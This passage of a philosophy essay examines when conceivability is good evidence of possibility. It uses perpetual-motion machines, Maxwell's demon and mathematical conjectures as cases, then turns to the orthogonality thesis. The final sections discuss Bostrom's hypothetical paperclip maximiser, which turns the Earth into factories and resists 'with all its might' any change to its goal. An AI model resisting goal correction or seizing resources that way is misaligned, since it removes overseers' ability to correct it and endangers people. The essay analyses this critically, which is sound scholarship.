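He also thought he had seen a perpetual-motion machine. Johann Bessler, a German inventor who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited a small wheel in 1712 and then built larger and larger ones, all with their insides covered. In 1717 and 1718 the ruler of Hesse-Kassel sealed one in a room for several weeks and found it turning rapidly when he opened the door. 's Gravesande examined the wheel in 1721 and wrote to Newton that no outside power turned it. But in 1727 Orffyreus's maid ran away and said that she, Orffyreus and members of his family had always turned the wheels from the next room. 's Gravesande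 replied that he paid "little attention to what a servant can say about machines".

As Reid said, whatever is actual is possible, so a working machine would have settled the matter. But the evidence from a wheel that seemed to run by itself was only as reliable as the inspection of it. Leibniz too had recommended the wheel as a valuable invention, though he thought gravity alone could not drive one. His associate Johann Bernoulli suggested that some other "active principle" was helping gravity. Desaguliers' argument could not rule this out, because it covered only machines driven by gravity.

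### From repeated failure to a general law

An inventor could nearly always explain a failure without giving up the idea. Hiscox (1927), in *Mechanical Appliances and Novelties of Construction*, describes a machine with bladders that were supposed to fill and empty in turn, and reports that people blamed friction when it didn't work. If friction was the only obstacle, better bearings might be enough. Leibniz found a deeper fault in a design that used magnets. Daily Philosophy quotes him saying that the middle magnet, which seemed to keep the machine going, stopped it "by a malicious compensation". But he had found the fault in only one machine, so another inventor could still try placing the magnet elsewhere.

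Still, a long run of failures is evidence that something is impossible. A great many people had tried hard to build perpetual-motion machines, and they had every reason to want to succeed. The lack of a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was weaker evidence than it seemed, because hardly anyone had looked for one.

On 3 May 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compasses. According to *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005), the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of angles. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on squaring the circle since 1686. The one that finally prompted the ban was by the Duke of Orléans's valet, who had deduced that π is 256/81 from his own theory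 that the square root of a quantity is an eighth of it.

The reasons Jacob quotes are about circle-squaring. The academicians said seventy years had taught them that criticising false solutions was useless, because it could not change their authors' minds. They also wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards. They knew they had no complete proof that the problem was impossible. In 1701 the Academy's journal had said that geometers would long ago have declared it impossible if they had been willing to accept strong likelihood instead of proof. Ferdinand Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882.

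The vote was therefore a decision about how to spend time, and a sensible one even if there was a small chance that somebody would send in a correct solution. It had no bearing on whether perpetual motion was possible, and it did not end the rumour about prizes. In 1852 Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* complained that many Americans still believed the French Academy and the Royal Society were offering great prizes for it.

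The situation changed in the 1840s, when Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Hermann von Helmholtz and others established the law of conservation of energy. Joule let falling weights turn paddles in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. In modern units, it takes about 4.2 joules of work to warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius. He got much the same figure when he produced the heat with an electric current or by compressing air.

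If these figures had differed, somebody could in principle have built a machine that gained energy each time it converted energy by one route and back by another. Each measurement of a conversion rate therefore also tested whether perpetual motion was possible. Joule's results also undermined the usual excuse that friction was what made the machines fail. Friction turns mechanical energy into heat without destroying any, so a machine without friction would keep its energy but would still produce no surplus.

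Conservation of energy means that the energy entering a machine, minus the energy leaving it, equals the change in the energy stored inside. A machine that works in cycles returns to the same state after each one, so its stored energy does not change over a full cycle. The work it does therefore cannot exceed the energy that enters, and if none enters, it does no work. This argument applies equally to wheels, magnets, bladders and designs that nobody had yet drawn. We can therefore reject a proposal without finding its flaw, provided that we have not overlooked an energy supply, such as someone turning the machine from the next room.

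Nobody had proved the law the way mathematicians prove a theorem. Helmholtz, like Stevin, started by assuming that perpetual motion is impossible. Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* says that thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, also took this impossibility as an axiom. The axiom alone would be a poor argument, but physicists drew many consequences from it that they could measure independently, and the measurements agreed with them. By the end of the 1840s, anyone who believed in perpetual motion had to explain Joule's figures as well as everybody's failure to build a machine.

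Some people still believed perpetual motion was possible. An old newspaper item, *The First Idea Of Perpetual Motion*, counts eighty-six English and twenty-three French patents for it between 1860 and 1869. The patentees included a colonial bishop and a professor of philosophy.

### Machines that would run on heat

Conservation of energy does not rule out another kind of free power. Cooling a kilogram of water by one degree releases about 4,200 joules, enough to lift it more than 400 metres. A ship that could turn this heat into motion would cross the ocean without fuel and without creating any energy, leaving slightly colder water behind it. Physicists call such a device a perpetual-motion machine of the second kind.

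The second law of thermodynamics rules it out. Under one form of the law, no machine working in cycles can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. Under another, the total *entropy* of an isolated system never decreases. A body at absolute temperature *T* that gives up a small amount of heat *Q* loses *Q*/*T* of entropy. The sea would lose entropy as it gave up heat to the ship's engine, and nothing else would gain any, so the total would decrease.

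James Clerk Maxwell doubted that the second law of thermodynamics was exact. *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2026) quotes the letter in which he described a tiny being who guards a hole between two vessels of gas. The being opens a weightless slide to let fast molecules through in one direction and slow molecules through in the other, and closes it to all others. One vessel gets hotter and the other colder, although the being has done no work. An ordinary engine could then run on the temperature difference. Maxwell added that people could not do this themselves, "not being clever enough". The being became known as Maxwell's demon.

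The demon is plausible because heat is the motion of molecules, and classical mechanics allows any motion to run backwards. For every way a gas can evolve towards higher entropy, there is a reverse path along which its entropy falls. The second law describes what is overwhelmingly likely. For example, the chance that a hundred molecules moving at random are all in the left half of a box is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, and a cupful of air has more than 10²¹ molecules. Museo Galileo concludes that perpetual motion is not impossible in theory, only extremely improbable. But a machine has to deliver work repeatedly, so a single lucky fluctuation isn't enough. The demon suggests that a device might do this by waiting for useful fluctuations and exploiting them.

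In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in a box whose walls are at temperature *T*.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which side the molecule is on.
2. It lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side like a piston, which lifts a weight. The molecule makes up the energy it loses by taking heat from the walls.
3. When the partition reaches the end, the demon removes it, and the box is as it was at the start.

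On average, one molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The total work it does as its volume grows from half the box to the whole box is *kT* ln 2. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle. The engine seems to produce this work entirely from heat at one temperature.

Szilard thought that finding the molecule must produce enough entropy to save the second law, and Léon Brillouin later made a similar argument. According to *The Physics of Information* (2007), Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that this was wrong, because a measurement can in principle be reversible and produce no entropy. He traced the necessary entropy to the demon's memory instead. After the box returns to its original state, the demon still has a record of "left" or "right", which it must erase to complete the cycle.

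Rolf Landauer had worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a memory in 1961. Before the demon resets its memory, the memory is equally likely to be in either of two states. Afterwards it is in one standard state, whichever it was in before. Its entropy has therefore fallen by *k* ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The erasure therefore releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, and that energy must be supplied as work. *The physics of forgetting* points out that this exactly cancels what the engine produced. A demon with a large blank memory could delay the erasure, but it would use up the blank memory as it ran.

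In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's bound with a microscopic glass bead in water. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. They erased this bit by lowering the barrier between the traps and nudging the bead into the same trap wherever it had started. The slower the erasure, the less heat it released on average, and the average levelled off near *kT* ln 2. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) also reports that experiments have confirmed the principle's predictions.

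It is less clear that Landauer's principle explains why the demon fails. *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* objects that Landauer derived the principle by assuming the second law, so Bennett cannot use it to show that the second law holds. The derivation above does use the second law when it says the surroundings must gain whatever entropy the memory loses. Kastner raises the same objection to Szilard's argument.

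The bead experiment partly answers this objection, because it supports the principle without assuming anything about demons. But it shows only that one ordinary device obeys the bound, and the dispute is about whether every possible device must. *Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) therefore separates the claim that erasing a memory produces entropy from the claim that this is what defeats the demon, which someone can doubt while accepting the first.

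Mechanics also provides some support. Reversible laws never take two different starting states to the same final state. So if the memory ends up the same whether it recorded "left" or "right", the difference must survive somewhere else, for instance in the motion of the surrounding molecules. This reasoning doesn't assume the second law, but it needs further assumptions about probability to yield a definite amount of heat.

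Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether a demon is possible. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue that a demon is compatible with fundamental physics and could exist in our world. Kastner thinks they reach this conclusion by treating the randomness of molecules as human ignorance, which a better-informed being would not share. In her view the randomness is real, and the energy needed to locate a molecule under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle stops the demon before it has any information to erase. If she is right, the second law holds but Bennett's explanation is wrong. Nobody has built a working machine of the second kind, but the case against it is less settled than the case against machines that create energy.

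### Could the laws have been different?

Worcester wanted a wheel that would keep turning in an actual workshop. He was wrong to think this was physically possible, whether or not such a wheel could work under other laws of nature. It would still fail under different laws if they kept gravity steady, because the geometry would be the same.

However, we can also suppose that gravity were ten per cent weaker at night. Lifting a weight after dark would then take 9 joules and lowering it in the morning would release 10, so we would gain a joule every day. Energy conservation would not hold in such a world because it depends on the laws staying the same over time, as Emmy Noether proved in 1918. Reflection alone does not seem to refute this story. If the laws of nature could have been like that, perpetual motion is metaphysically possible, and a person who imagines it is wrong only about what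 is physically possible.

Whether perpetual-motion machines could have been possible depends on what laws of nature are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* divides philosophers into Humeans, who regard laws as regularities in what happens, and Necessitarians, who think that laws are in some sense necessary. A Humean seems to have little reason to deny that events could have followed another pattern. Some philosophers who think that laws involve a kind of necessity also accept that there could have been different laws.

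Scientific essentialists usually hold that a lead weight that pulls less at night, as the story requires, is metaphysically as well as physically impossible. As PhilPapers summarises their view, at least some properties have their causal powers essentially, and the laws depend on those powers. For example, part of what it is to have negative charge is to repel other things with negative charge, so there could not have been electrons that attracted each other. Anything that behaved like that would not be an electron. Similarly, if mass has its gravitational pull essentially, then whatever pulls less at night isn't mass. The person who tells the story has imagined "fool's mass", just as someone who imagines XYZ in the rivers has imagined "fool's water".

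This conclusion does not rule out every perpetual-motion machine. Unlike "lead", which names a kind of stuff, "perpetual-motion machine" describes what a device does, whatever it is made of. Essentialists who accept that there could have been a world of fool's mass should also accept that a wheel made of it could have run forever. To rule out perpetual motion altogether, they need the stronger claim that there could not have been properties whose laws failed to conserve energy, which is harder to derive from the natures of lead and iron.

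Essentialism is also controversial. Bird (2005), in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, defends it against the objections that laws are contingent and that it cannot account for some kinds of law. Conservation of energy looks like a difficult case for it, because the law limits what all properties can do together and does not describe the power of any one of them. Drewery, in *Essentialism and the Necessity of the Laws of Nature*, finds that the essentialists' arguments do not show that all causal laws are necessary. She allows that the laws may still be necessary, but argues that reflection alone cannot establish this.

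## How an illusion of possibility is found out

Water that is XYZ rather than H2O, the truth of Euler's conjecture and Worcester's overbalanced wheel each seemed possible because of a different mistake. On Kripke's account, a person who pictures XYZ in the rivers is imagining something possible but wrongly describing it as water. A mathematician who believes a false conjecture describes it correctly but has not seen that it conflicts with other things he accepts. Worcester left out of his calculation the work of shifting the weights outwards and back in.

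| Error | What exposed it | Kind of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing what one imagines (water that is XYZ) | Chemical analysis, together with the premise that a liquid could not have had another composition | Metaphysical, if the premise is true |
| Not seeing a consequence (false conjectures) | A counterexample or a proof | Conceptual, and therefore also metaphysical and physical |
| Leaving out a quantity that must balance (perpetual motion) | Adding up the work over a full turn and, later, the law of conservation of energy | Physical, and perhaps metaphysical |

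More thought would have exposed some of these illusions but not others. Nobody could work out the composition of water by thinking about it, but thought alone was enough to refute Frege's law. Perpetual motion falls in between. We can refute Worcester's wheel by geometry if we assume that gravity is steady, but 's Gravesande's argument for a perpetual motion machine was consistent, and he gave it up only after dropping weights into clay.

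In *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), Yablo describes a pattern that fits all of these errors. When someone finds *p* conceivable although *p* is impossible, there is some *q* such that:

1. *q* is true.
2. If *q* is true, *p* is impossible.
3. The person finds *p* conceivable because he does not know that *q* is true, or does not realise that it makes *p* impossible.

For water, *q* is the fact that water consists of H2O. For Euler's conjecture, it is the fact that Lander and Parkin's four fifth powers add up to a fifth power. For the wheel, it is the fact that gravity does no work overall on a weight that returns to its starting height. A critic who suspects an illusion therefore has to find *q*.

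### Five tests

The simplest way to show that something is possible is to give an example. Alpöge did this with his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which anyone who can add fractions can check.

An example shows that something is possible only if it fits the whole description and someone has inspected it properly. Orffyreus's wheel turned for weeks in a sealed room, but his maid said that people were turning it. Even if nobody had been, running for weeks would not have shown that a wheel could run forever. If nobody can produce an example, how much that matters depends on how likely the search was to find one. Generations of inventors tried and failed to achieve perpetual motion, which was good evidence that it was impossible. Checking Pólya's conjecture up to a million, however, gave little reason to think it had no exceptions.

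We can also try to derive a contradiction from the description. If we succeed, the thing is impossible in every sense, and we need no experiments. But people sometimes use a premise that was not part of the description. They then show only that the two conflict, and an opponent can reject the premise, as Hume did when he denied that geometry is exact enough to apply to his indivisible points.

Finding a contradiction in an idea shows that it is impossible, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is possible. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen compares this to reading a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable. We can trust the marks, but an unmarked island may be uninhabitable too. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) adds an example from Alvin Plantinga, a prime number that is also a prime minister. Such a thing is impossible, but logic alone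 yields no contradiction, because we first have to add that numbers cannot hold office.

A general law can rule out a whole class of proposals, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It needs support from something other than the failures it is supposed to explain, or it only summarises them. Joule's measurements gave conservation of energy such support because they came from experiments with paddles and electric currents, not from failed perpetual-motion machines. The law also has to cover the case in question. Desaguliers' argument about gravity, for example, did not cover Bernoulli's "active principle". Even a law of nature that covers the case directly shows only that something is physically impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* explains, philosophers usually think that the laws of nature do not restrict metaphysical possibility.

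Another test is to find out what the thing really is, as chemists did with water. We also need Salmon's third premise, that a liquid could not have had a different composition, which chemists cannot test. The method suits words like "gold" and "water", which people use for a particular kind of stuff. It is much less useful for a description like "machine that runs forever", which applies to anything that fits it, whatever it is made of. The result can also be narrower than it sounds, since the liquid on Twin Earth would still quench a traveller's thirst even though it isn't water.

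Finally, we can ask whether the thing would seem possible even if it were impossible. For example, the tables that made li(*x*), Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, seem always too high would have looked the same whether or not there was an exception far beyond them. This is a reason to stop treating the tables as strong evidence, but it does not show that there is an exception.

Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, so Yablo sets a strict condition on one of them, the claim that someone is mistaken about what he has conceived. We may make this claim only if the person could come to recognise the mistake himself. A review of Yablo's collection *Thoughts* calls this condition the "psycho-analytic standard". deRosset similarly demands that an explanation be acceptable to the person who has the illusion.

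### How far to trust what we conceive

People never apply these tests to most things that seem possible. They judge, for example, that a table could have stood somewhere else and check no further, so it matters how far such a judgment can be trusted on its own.

Yablo thinks that conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, unless something defeats that evidence, much as seeing a table is evidence that there is a table. Hartl (2015) explains in *Modal scepticism, Yablo-style conceivability, and analogical reasoning* that, for Yablo, a person conceives of *p* when she can imagine a world that she takes to make *p* true. She does not have to imagine the whole world in detail, but she must do more than understand *p* and fail to refute it. If every world she can imagine seems to her to make *p* false, *p* is inconceivable for her.

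Often neither is the case, and then conceiving does not settle the question. Yablo says this about Goldbach's conjecture. He can imagine a computer announcing an exception, but that leaves open whether the number really is an exception. He can therefore hold that conceiving is evidence of possibility without having to say that both the conjecture and its negation are probably possible.

Yablo also claimed that philosophers have found no serious alternative basis for claims about possibility. *Modal epistemology made concrete* notes that this may seem exaggerated, since other accounts base such claims on knowledge of concepts, of essences and of what would happen if things were different.

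Van Inwagen accepts much of Yablo's account but thinks that people can't meet its standard on questions far from everyday life. He doesn't doubt that his table could have stood two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He also accepts that mathematics and chemistry help us find out what is possible. But he denies that anybody can know, without divine revelation, whether there could be a perfect being, a person without a body, or a transparent sheet of solid iron three inches thick.

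In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote van Inwagen on transparent iron. We can imagine a Nobel Prize winner thanking the supporters of her long search for transparent iron and then holding up something that looks like a lump of glass. But hoaxers could stage the same scene, so what we have imagined doesn't settle whether the lump is iron. To settle that, he thinks we would have to imagine the iron's structure in about as much detail as physicists use to explain superconductivity.

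He compares confidence about remote possibilities to the confidence people once had about how far away the stars were. They were good at judging distances on the ground and did not realise that the same ability was unreliable for the sky.

He also points out that claims about remote possibilities can come in conflicting pairs. A dualist says that he could have existed without anything material. He would then have been immaterial, and if whatever is immaterial is essentially so, he is immaterial now. A materialist can say just as confidently that he could have existed without anything *immaterial*, and conclude by parallel reasoning that he is material now. If both are right about essences, at least one of them is wrong about what is possible.

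Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object to van Inwagen's demand for detail, which he defends by saying that whatever is possible must be true in some complete possible world, so we have to imagine enough of such a world. They reply that there may be no complete worlds. Perhaps we could always make a possible situation more specific, just as we might always divide a stretch of time into shorter ones without ever reaching an instant. Even if there are complete worlds, people need not learn what is possible by imagining them. Philosophers define a possible world in terms of possibility, so it seems more natural to know what is possible first.

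Hartl argues that this scepticism is either unfounded or unlimited. Someone who imagines the table two feet to the left does not imagine its molecules either. If this lack of detail undermines the claim about the iron, it should also undermine the claim about the table, and then we know hardly anything about what is possible. If it does not undermine the claim about the table, van Inwagen needs a reason to apply a stricter standard to the iron.

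We have a specific reason to suspect that a thick sheet of iron could not be transparent, but it has little to do with remoteness. The electrons that make iron a metal also make it opaque. We have no similar reason to doubt that the table could have stood elsewhere. Still, the reason about iron is not conclusive. In 2009 physicists reported that sodium, normally a shiny metal, becomes transparent at about two million times atmospheric pressure. Nobody could have discovered this by picturing a lump of clear sodium, so van Inwagen seems right about the Nobel ceremony. But the ceremony is inadequate because of a fact about metals, and a different remote possibility may not have this problem.

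Van Inwagen might also be defended on the grounds that evolution made people reliable only about possibilities close to everyday life. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri find this unpromising, because a similar argument would undermine arithmetic. Our ancestors never had to deal with large primes, yet we trust our reasoning about them. Their reply is only partly convincing, because with large numbers we mostly trust calculation and proof. Pólya's conjecture shows how badly an impression from small numbers can mislead.

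Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri prefer to start from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson's account, in which we suppose that *p* is true and work out what else would be true. If we find no contradiction, and do not put this down to a defect in our search, we judge *p* to be possible. This method does not require a complete world, but we still have to decide whether the search was good enough. They defend a weaker sceptical claim than van Inwagen's, but they think it still supports his advice about philosophical method.

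### An invented calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rate of error. Suppose that before we consider how a claim seems to us, we think it has a 0.5 chance of being possible. Suppose also that a possible thing seems possible 95% of the time, and let *e* be the chance that an *impossible* thing seems possible. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is possible, given that it seems possible, is

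0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × *e*).

If *e* is 5%, this comes to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95. If *e* is 60%, it comes to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.3), or about 0.61. The claim may seem equally possible in both cases, so we cannot find out which rate applies by examining how it seems. If *e* were 95%, the result would be 0.5, the probability we started with, so the appearance would be no evidence.

Looking for mistakes can help. Suppose that *e*, the share of impossible claims that seem possible, is 60%, and that a search for contradictions would expose four out of five of those claims. Only 12% of impossible claims would seem possible and survive the search. If our claim survives, the probability that it is possible rises from 0.61 to about 0.89. If the search had no real chance of finding anything, the probability stays at 0.61.

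Agreement between people is much weaker evidence of possibility than we might expect, because people who share a concept usually share its gaps. If ten people's errors were independent, their agreement that something seemed possible would raise the probability that it is possible to about 0.99, even with *e* at 60%. But those who found Frege's law obvious were probably all thinking of ordinary sets, like the set of planets, so the tenth person's agreement added little to the first's.

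To estimate the real value of *e*, we would need a fair sample of impossible things and a count of how many seemed possible. It is hard to say what a fair sample would be. We can make the rate as low as we like by adding more examples like married bachelors and five-sided squares. If we take only famous mistakes, the rate is close to 100%, because nobody would remember them if they had not seemed possible.

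We also can't score the most disputed cases. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible, so they can't agree on whether judging them possible is an error. It would also be hard to predict the error rate from how people form these judgments. The philosopher Jonathan Ichikawa observes that how people form them is a psychological question with complicated data, and that traditional philosophical methods are not well suited to answering it.

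The rate of modal illusions almost certainly varies by subject. People who move furniture soon find out whether a piano will go round the bend in the stairs, and they learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such feedback about disembodied minds. The rate also varies with expertise. An engineer used to adding up the work over a full cycle will rarely believe in an overbalanced wheel that would impress most other people.

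The figure of 95% is no more certain, because possible things can seem impossible. Gowers, for example, did not expect any arrangement of points to do much better than Erdős's grids.

If two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So we cannot assign a probability of 0.95 to both the dualist's and the materialist's conflicting claims about what is possible, however possible each seems.

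### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the support that evidence gives to a conclusion. In *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, Mizrahi and Morrow use the epistemologist John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion, which may still be true.

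The proof about the square and its diagonal is a rebutting defeater for the belief that a common unit is possible. If we learned only that such a unit would seem possible to us whether or not it was, that would be an undercutting defeater. In the invented calculation, it would raise *e* to 95% and take us back to the 0.5 we started with, but no lower. Someone who has explained away an appearance of possibility therefore still needs another argument to show that the thing is impossible.

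Mizrahi and Morrow call the view that conceiving is good but defeasible evidence of possibility *defeasible modal rationalism*, and they think it faces a problem. If a person really can conceive of something impossible, they argue, only what they call a brute metaphysical law could make it impossible, because in their view nobody can really conceive of a contradiction. For example, there might be no possible world in which Thomas Dewey was president of the United States, although the idea contains no contradiction.

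They argue that if there are no brute laws, whatever is conceivable is possible, so conceiving of something is conclusive rather than defeasible evidence that it is possible. If there are such laws, it is unclear how anyone could discover them. For all we know, they could rule out most of what we can conceive, so we cannot say how likely an argument from conceivability is to succeed.

The argument is less damaging for ordinary thinkers than for ideal ones. Ordinary people overlook contradictions, so what seems conceivable to them can turn out to be impossible even if there are no brute laws. Mizrahi and Morrow can say that these people never really conceived of it. But then people often can't tell whether they have conceived of something or only seem to have, and they still need to know how strongly seeming to conceive of it supports its being possible.

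The worry about brute laws is hard to answer, but it is also very general. A law that nobody can discover might rule out a disembodied mind, and such a law might equally rule out moving the table two feet to the left. So the worry gives us no more reason to doubt that the first is possible than to doubt that the second is.

The remark that something "might be an illusion" has the same weakness, because it applies to every claim about possibility that nobody has confirmed with an example, and equally when something seems *impossible*. Someone who has estimated *e* has also already accounted for the chance of illusion. The figure of 0.61 is based on the assumption that 60% of impossible things seem possible, so a reminder that modal illusions exist is no reason to lower it. The reminder would be new information only to someone who had assumed that such appearances are never wrong.

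Yablo discusses a similar objection, that we should not trust what we conceive until we have independent evidence that it is not secretly impossible. He replies that we do not have to rule out every way we could be wrong. We trust our eyes without first checking the room for mirrors, but we should reconsider what we saw if somebody points one out.

To cast doubt on an apparent possibility, a critic has to name a likely source of error and give some reason to think it is at work in this case. A critic who appeals to Wright's condition that a concept must be adequate to the nature of the thing should say what our concept might leave out and why that would matter. Past errors in the same subject can also be a reason for doubt. After the failures of Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures, a mathematician has reason to distrust a similar pattern in a similar running total, even before anyone finds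 an exception.

A critic can cast doubt on a claim of possibility without proving it false. Hartl holds that justification for such claims comes in degrees, and the same is true of reasons for doubt. Ingham's argument about the zeros of the zeta function was a good reason to be less confident in Pólya's conjecture, sixteen years before Haselgrove disproved it.

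## The argument that a capable agent could have almost any fixed goal

A *paperclip maximiser* is an imaginary AI that is far more capable than any human and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that it might turn the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories if its programmers made a bad enough mistake. He thought it "seems perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have such an arbitrary goal and to resist "with all its might" any attempt to change it.

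The full claim is that for nearly any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake) and any level of capability, there could be an agent with that much capability that pursues the goal and keeps it. The fact that such an agent seems possible is weak support for the claim, since Worcester's wheel seemed possible too.

Someone who pictures a paperclip maximiser could be wrong about whether it is capable, whether its goal is arbitrary, or whether that goal is fixed. They may picture a flood of paperclips without the research and planning needed to produce it, in which case they have not imagined a capable agent. They may picture an agent that makes paperclips for the sake of something else, as a factory worker does. Such an agent would be an epistemic counterpart of the maximiser, as fool's water is of water. Or they may picture the agent at a single moment and assume that its goal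 stays the same, much as a drawing of Worcester's wheel shows only one position.

### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the part of the claim about capability and arbitrary goals. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

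Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be extremely good at planning for what he does care about.

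A blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), calls this reply a "dubious definitional game", because great skill at planning may itself make the man's attitude impossible to sustain. The definition answers the objection that a paperclip maximiser would not be wise, since Bostrom never claimed that it would be. But it doesn't establish whether skill at planning depends on having certain goals.

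Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. *General Purpose Intelligence* therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

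None of these exceptions applies to the goal of making paperclips. But a commenter on Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that defenders also exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If they went on to exclude every goal that proved incompatible with high intelligence, the thesis would be true by definition.

In a footnote, Bostrom limits his claim to logical possibility and says that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very hard in practice. This is close to what earlier sections called conceptual possibility, and it is a modest claim, since water that is XYZ is conceptually possible too. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, makes the stronger claim that it is "empirically-true-in-practice" that such agents are among the designs for a mind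 that would work. People who worry about real machines need something like this stronger claim.

Neither version implies that such an agent is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously, claiming that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may be a good reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, but it would show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible only if nothing without such needs could learn.

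### Reason and desire

Hume held that beliefs move people to act only in combination with a desire. Arbital quotes his remark that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact, including facts about morality, without acquiring a new final goal from those beliefs alone.

This removes one objection to the paperclip maximiser. It doesn't show that the maximiser is possible, because something other than its beliefs might rule it out.

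Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. If believing paperclips to be worthless gave an agent some motivation to stop making them, the agent might also have a desire for paperclips that always outweighs it. He adds that a highly intelligent system might not form such beliefs, or might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* objects that a moral belief that motivates at all would probably motivate very strongly. This seems too pessimistic, since people often do what they believe to be wrong, but their behavior shows only that a desire can sometimes override a moral belief. Bostrom needs a desire that would always do so, at any level of intelligence. The post's objection to the alien system is better. Bostrom says the system would support his thesis if someone could build it to pursue any given goal,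 but whether anyone could is what he is trying to show.

The same post notes that Bostrom gives no direct argument that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He mostly answers objections. He introduces the idea by appealing to conceivability, writing that "one can easily conceive" of an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Yudkowsky mentions an argument from the number of possible minds. If a complete description of a mind takes a million bits, there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 descriptions, so "some mind wants only paperclips" has an enormous number of chances to be true. He admits that the argument would work equally well for any other property. Arbital tests it on minds that think 2 + 2 = 5 and concludes that a sceptic need accept only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The argument may not support even that version,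 because a large number of candidates does not guarantee that any of them has a given property. There are infinitely many fractions, for example, but none equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side.

### An agent paid by the paperclip

In his best argument, Yudkowsky supposes that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would soon work out how to make a great many, by estimating how many each plan would produce and looking for a plan with a high estimate. The money is our reason for doing this, but it doesn't change how we do it. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need no abilities beyond these.

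The weak form of his thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be inefficient or twisted in any way, and is "as tractable" as its goal. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

People plan well for goals that mean nothing to them, which is better evidence for the argument than a mental picture of a paperclip maximiser. But people also have final goals of their own, and these may help them think. A chemist at a paperclip company may be good at her job because she is curious about metals. Yudkowsky replies that an agent that understood why research leads to more paperclips would do research for that reason. If we can see that curiosity would help, the agent can too, and it would investigate whatever a curious person would.

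That reply works for an agent that already understands the world at least as well as we do. It leaves open whether anything could come to understand the world that well without wanting to learn for its own sake. That question matters more to whether people could train such an agent than to whether one could exist.

Yudkowsky also says the strong form would be false if an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and if that blind spot limited its intelligence. A superintelligence that somebody was paying to make paperclips would not need the blind spot, so it could be more intelligent.

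### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong argues first about theoretical agents, then about AI systems as capable as people, and finally about superhuman ones.

Mathematicians have defined agents, such as AIXI, that would pursue any reward we specified but would need unlimited computing power. Armstrong imagines giving such an agent a goal *G* and asking it to design a machine for our world that pursues *G* efficiently. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself can't exist. Anyone who denies that the machine can exist must also hold that a highly motivated human society would fail to design it even if given a million years, and Armstrong calls such claims "extraordinarily strong".

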